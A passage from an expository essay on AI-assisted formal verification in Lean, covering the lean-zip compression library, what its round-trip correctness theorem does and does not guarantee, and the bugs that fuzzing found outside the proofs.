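AI models have since made such proofs far easier to produce. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe checking cryptographic code already in use. Software translates the code from the programming language Rust into Lean, and AI models supply the proofs. Klaus and colleagues argue that because the kernel checks every proof, "AI output cannot compromise soundness". The Collatz disproof, two months later, showed that this holds only if the kernel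 is sound. Even with a sound kernel, the proofs are about the Lean translation, so users have to trust the program that produced it.

The lean-zip library avoids this translation because its code is written in Lean. It is a version of zlib, a widely used library for compressing and restoring data. In the March talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving had converted zlib from C, passed its tests, and then proved the result correct "for every possible input".

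The theorem that de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, showed in a later talk is more exact:

if the data is smaller than 1 GiB, then decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The guarantee covers every compression level, and its limit of 1 GiB (1,073,741,824 bytes) excludes few files that people compress in practice. It gives stronger assurance against data loss than any amount of testing could.

But a program whose compress and decompress functions both return their input unchanged would satisfy the same theorem. This theorem doesn't require the compressed output to be smaller than the input or in a format other programs can read. Users need other theorems or the ordinary tests, which lean-zip also passed, to check those properties. The theorem also applies only to data that the library compressed. Attackers send files that no correct compressor would produce, and the theorem doesn't restrict how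 the library handles them.

Gopinathan, who later tracked down the Collatz bug, went looking for faults of this kind. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes AI-assisted testing that ran lean-zip on more than 100 million malformed inputs. The tests found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code, a type of fault that has troubled compression software written in C for decades, but they did find two faults outside the proofs. The unverified code that opens archives accepted the size a file gave for its contents without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash.

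The second fault was in the Lean runtime, the conventional code that manages memory for every Lean program. A request for an extremely large block of memory could overflow the calculation of its size, and the program would then write past the end of the block it received. The theorem treats the data as an abstract list of bytes, so it assumes that the runtime stores those bytes correctly.
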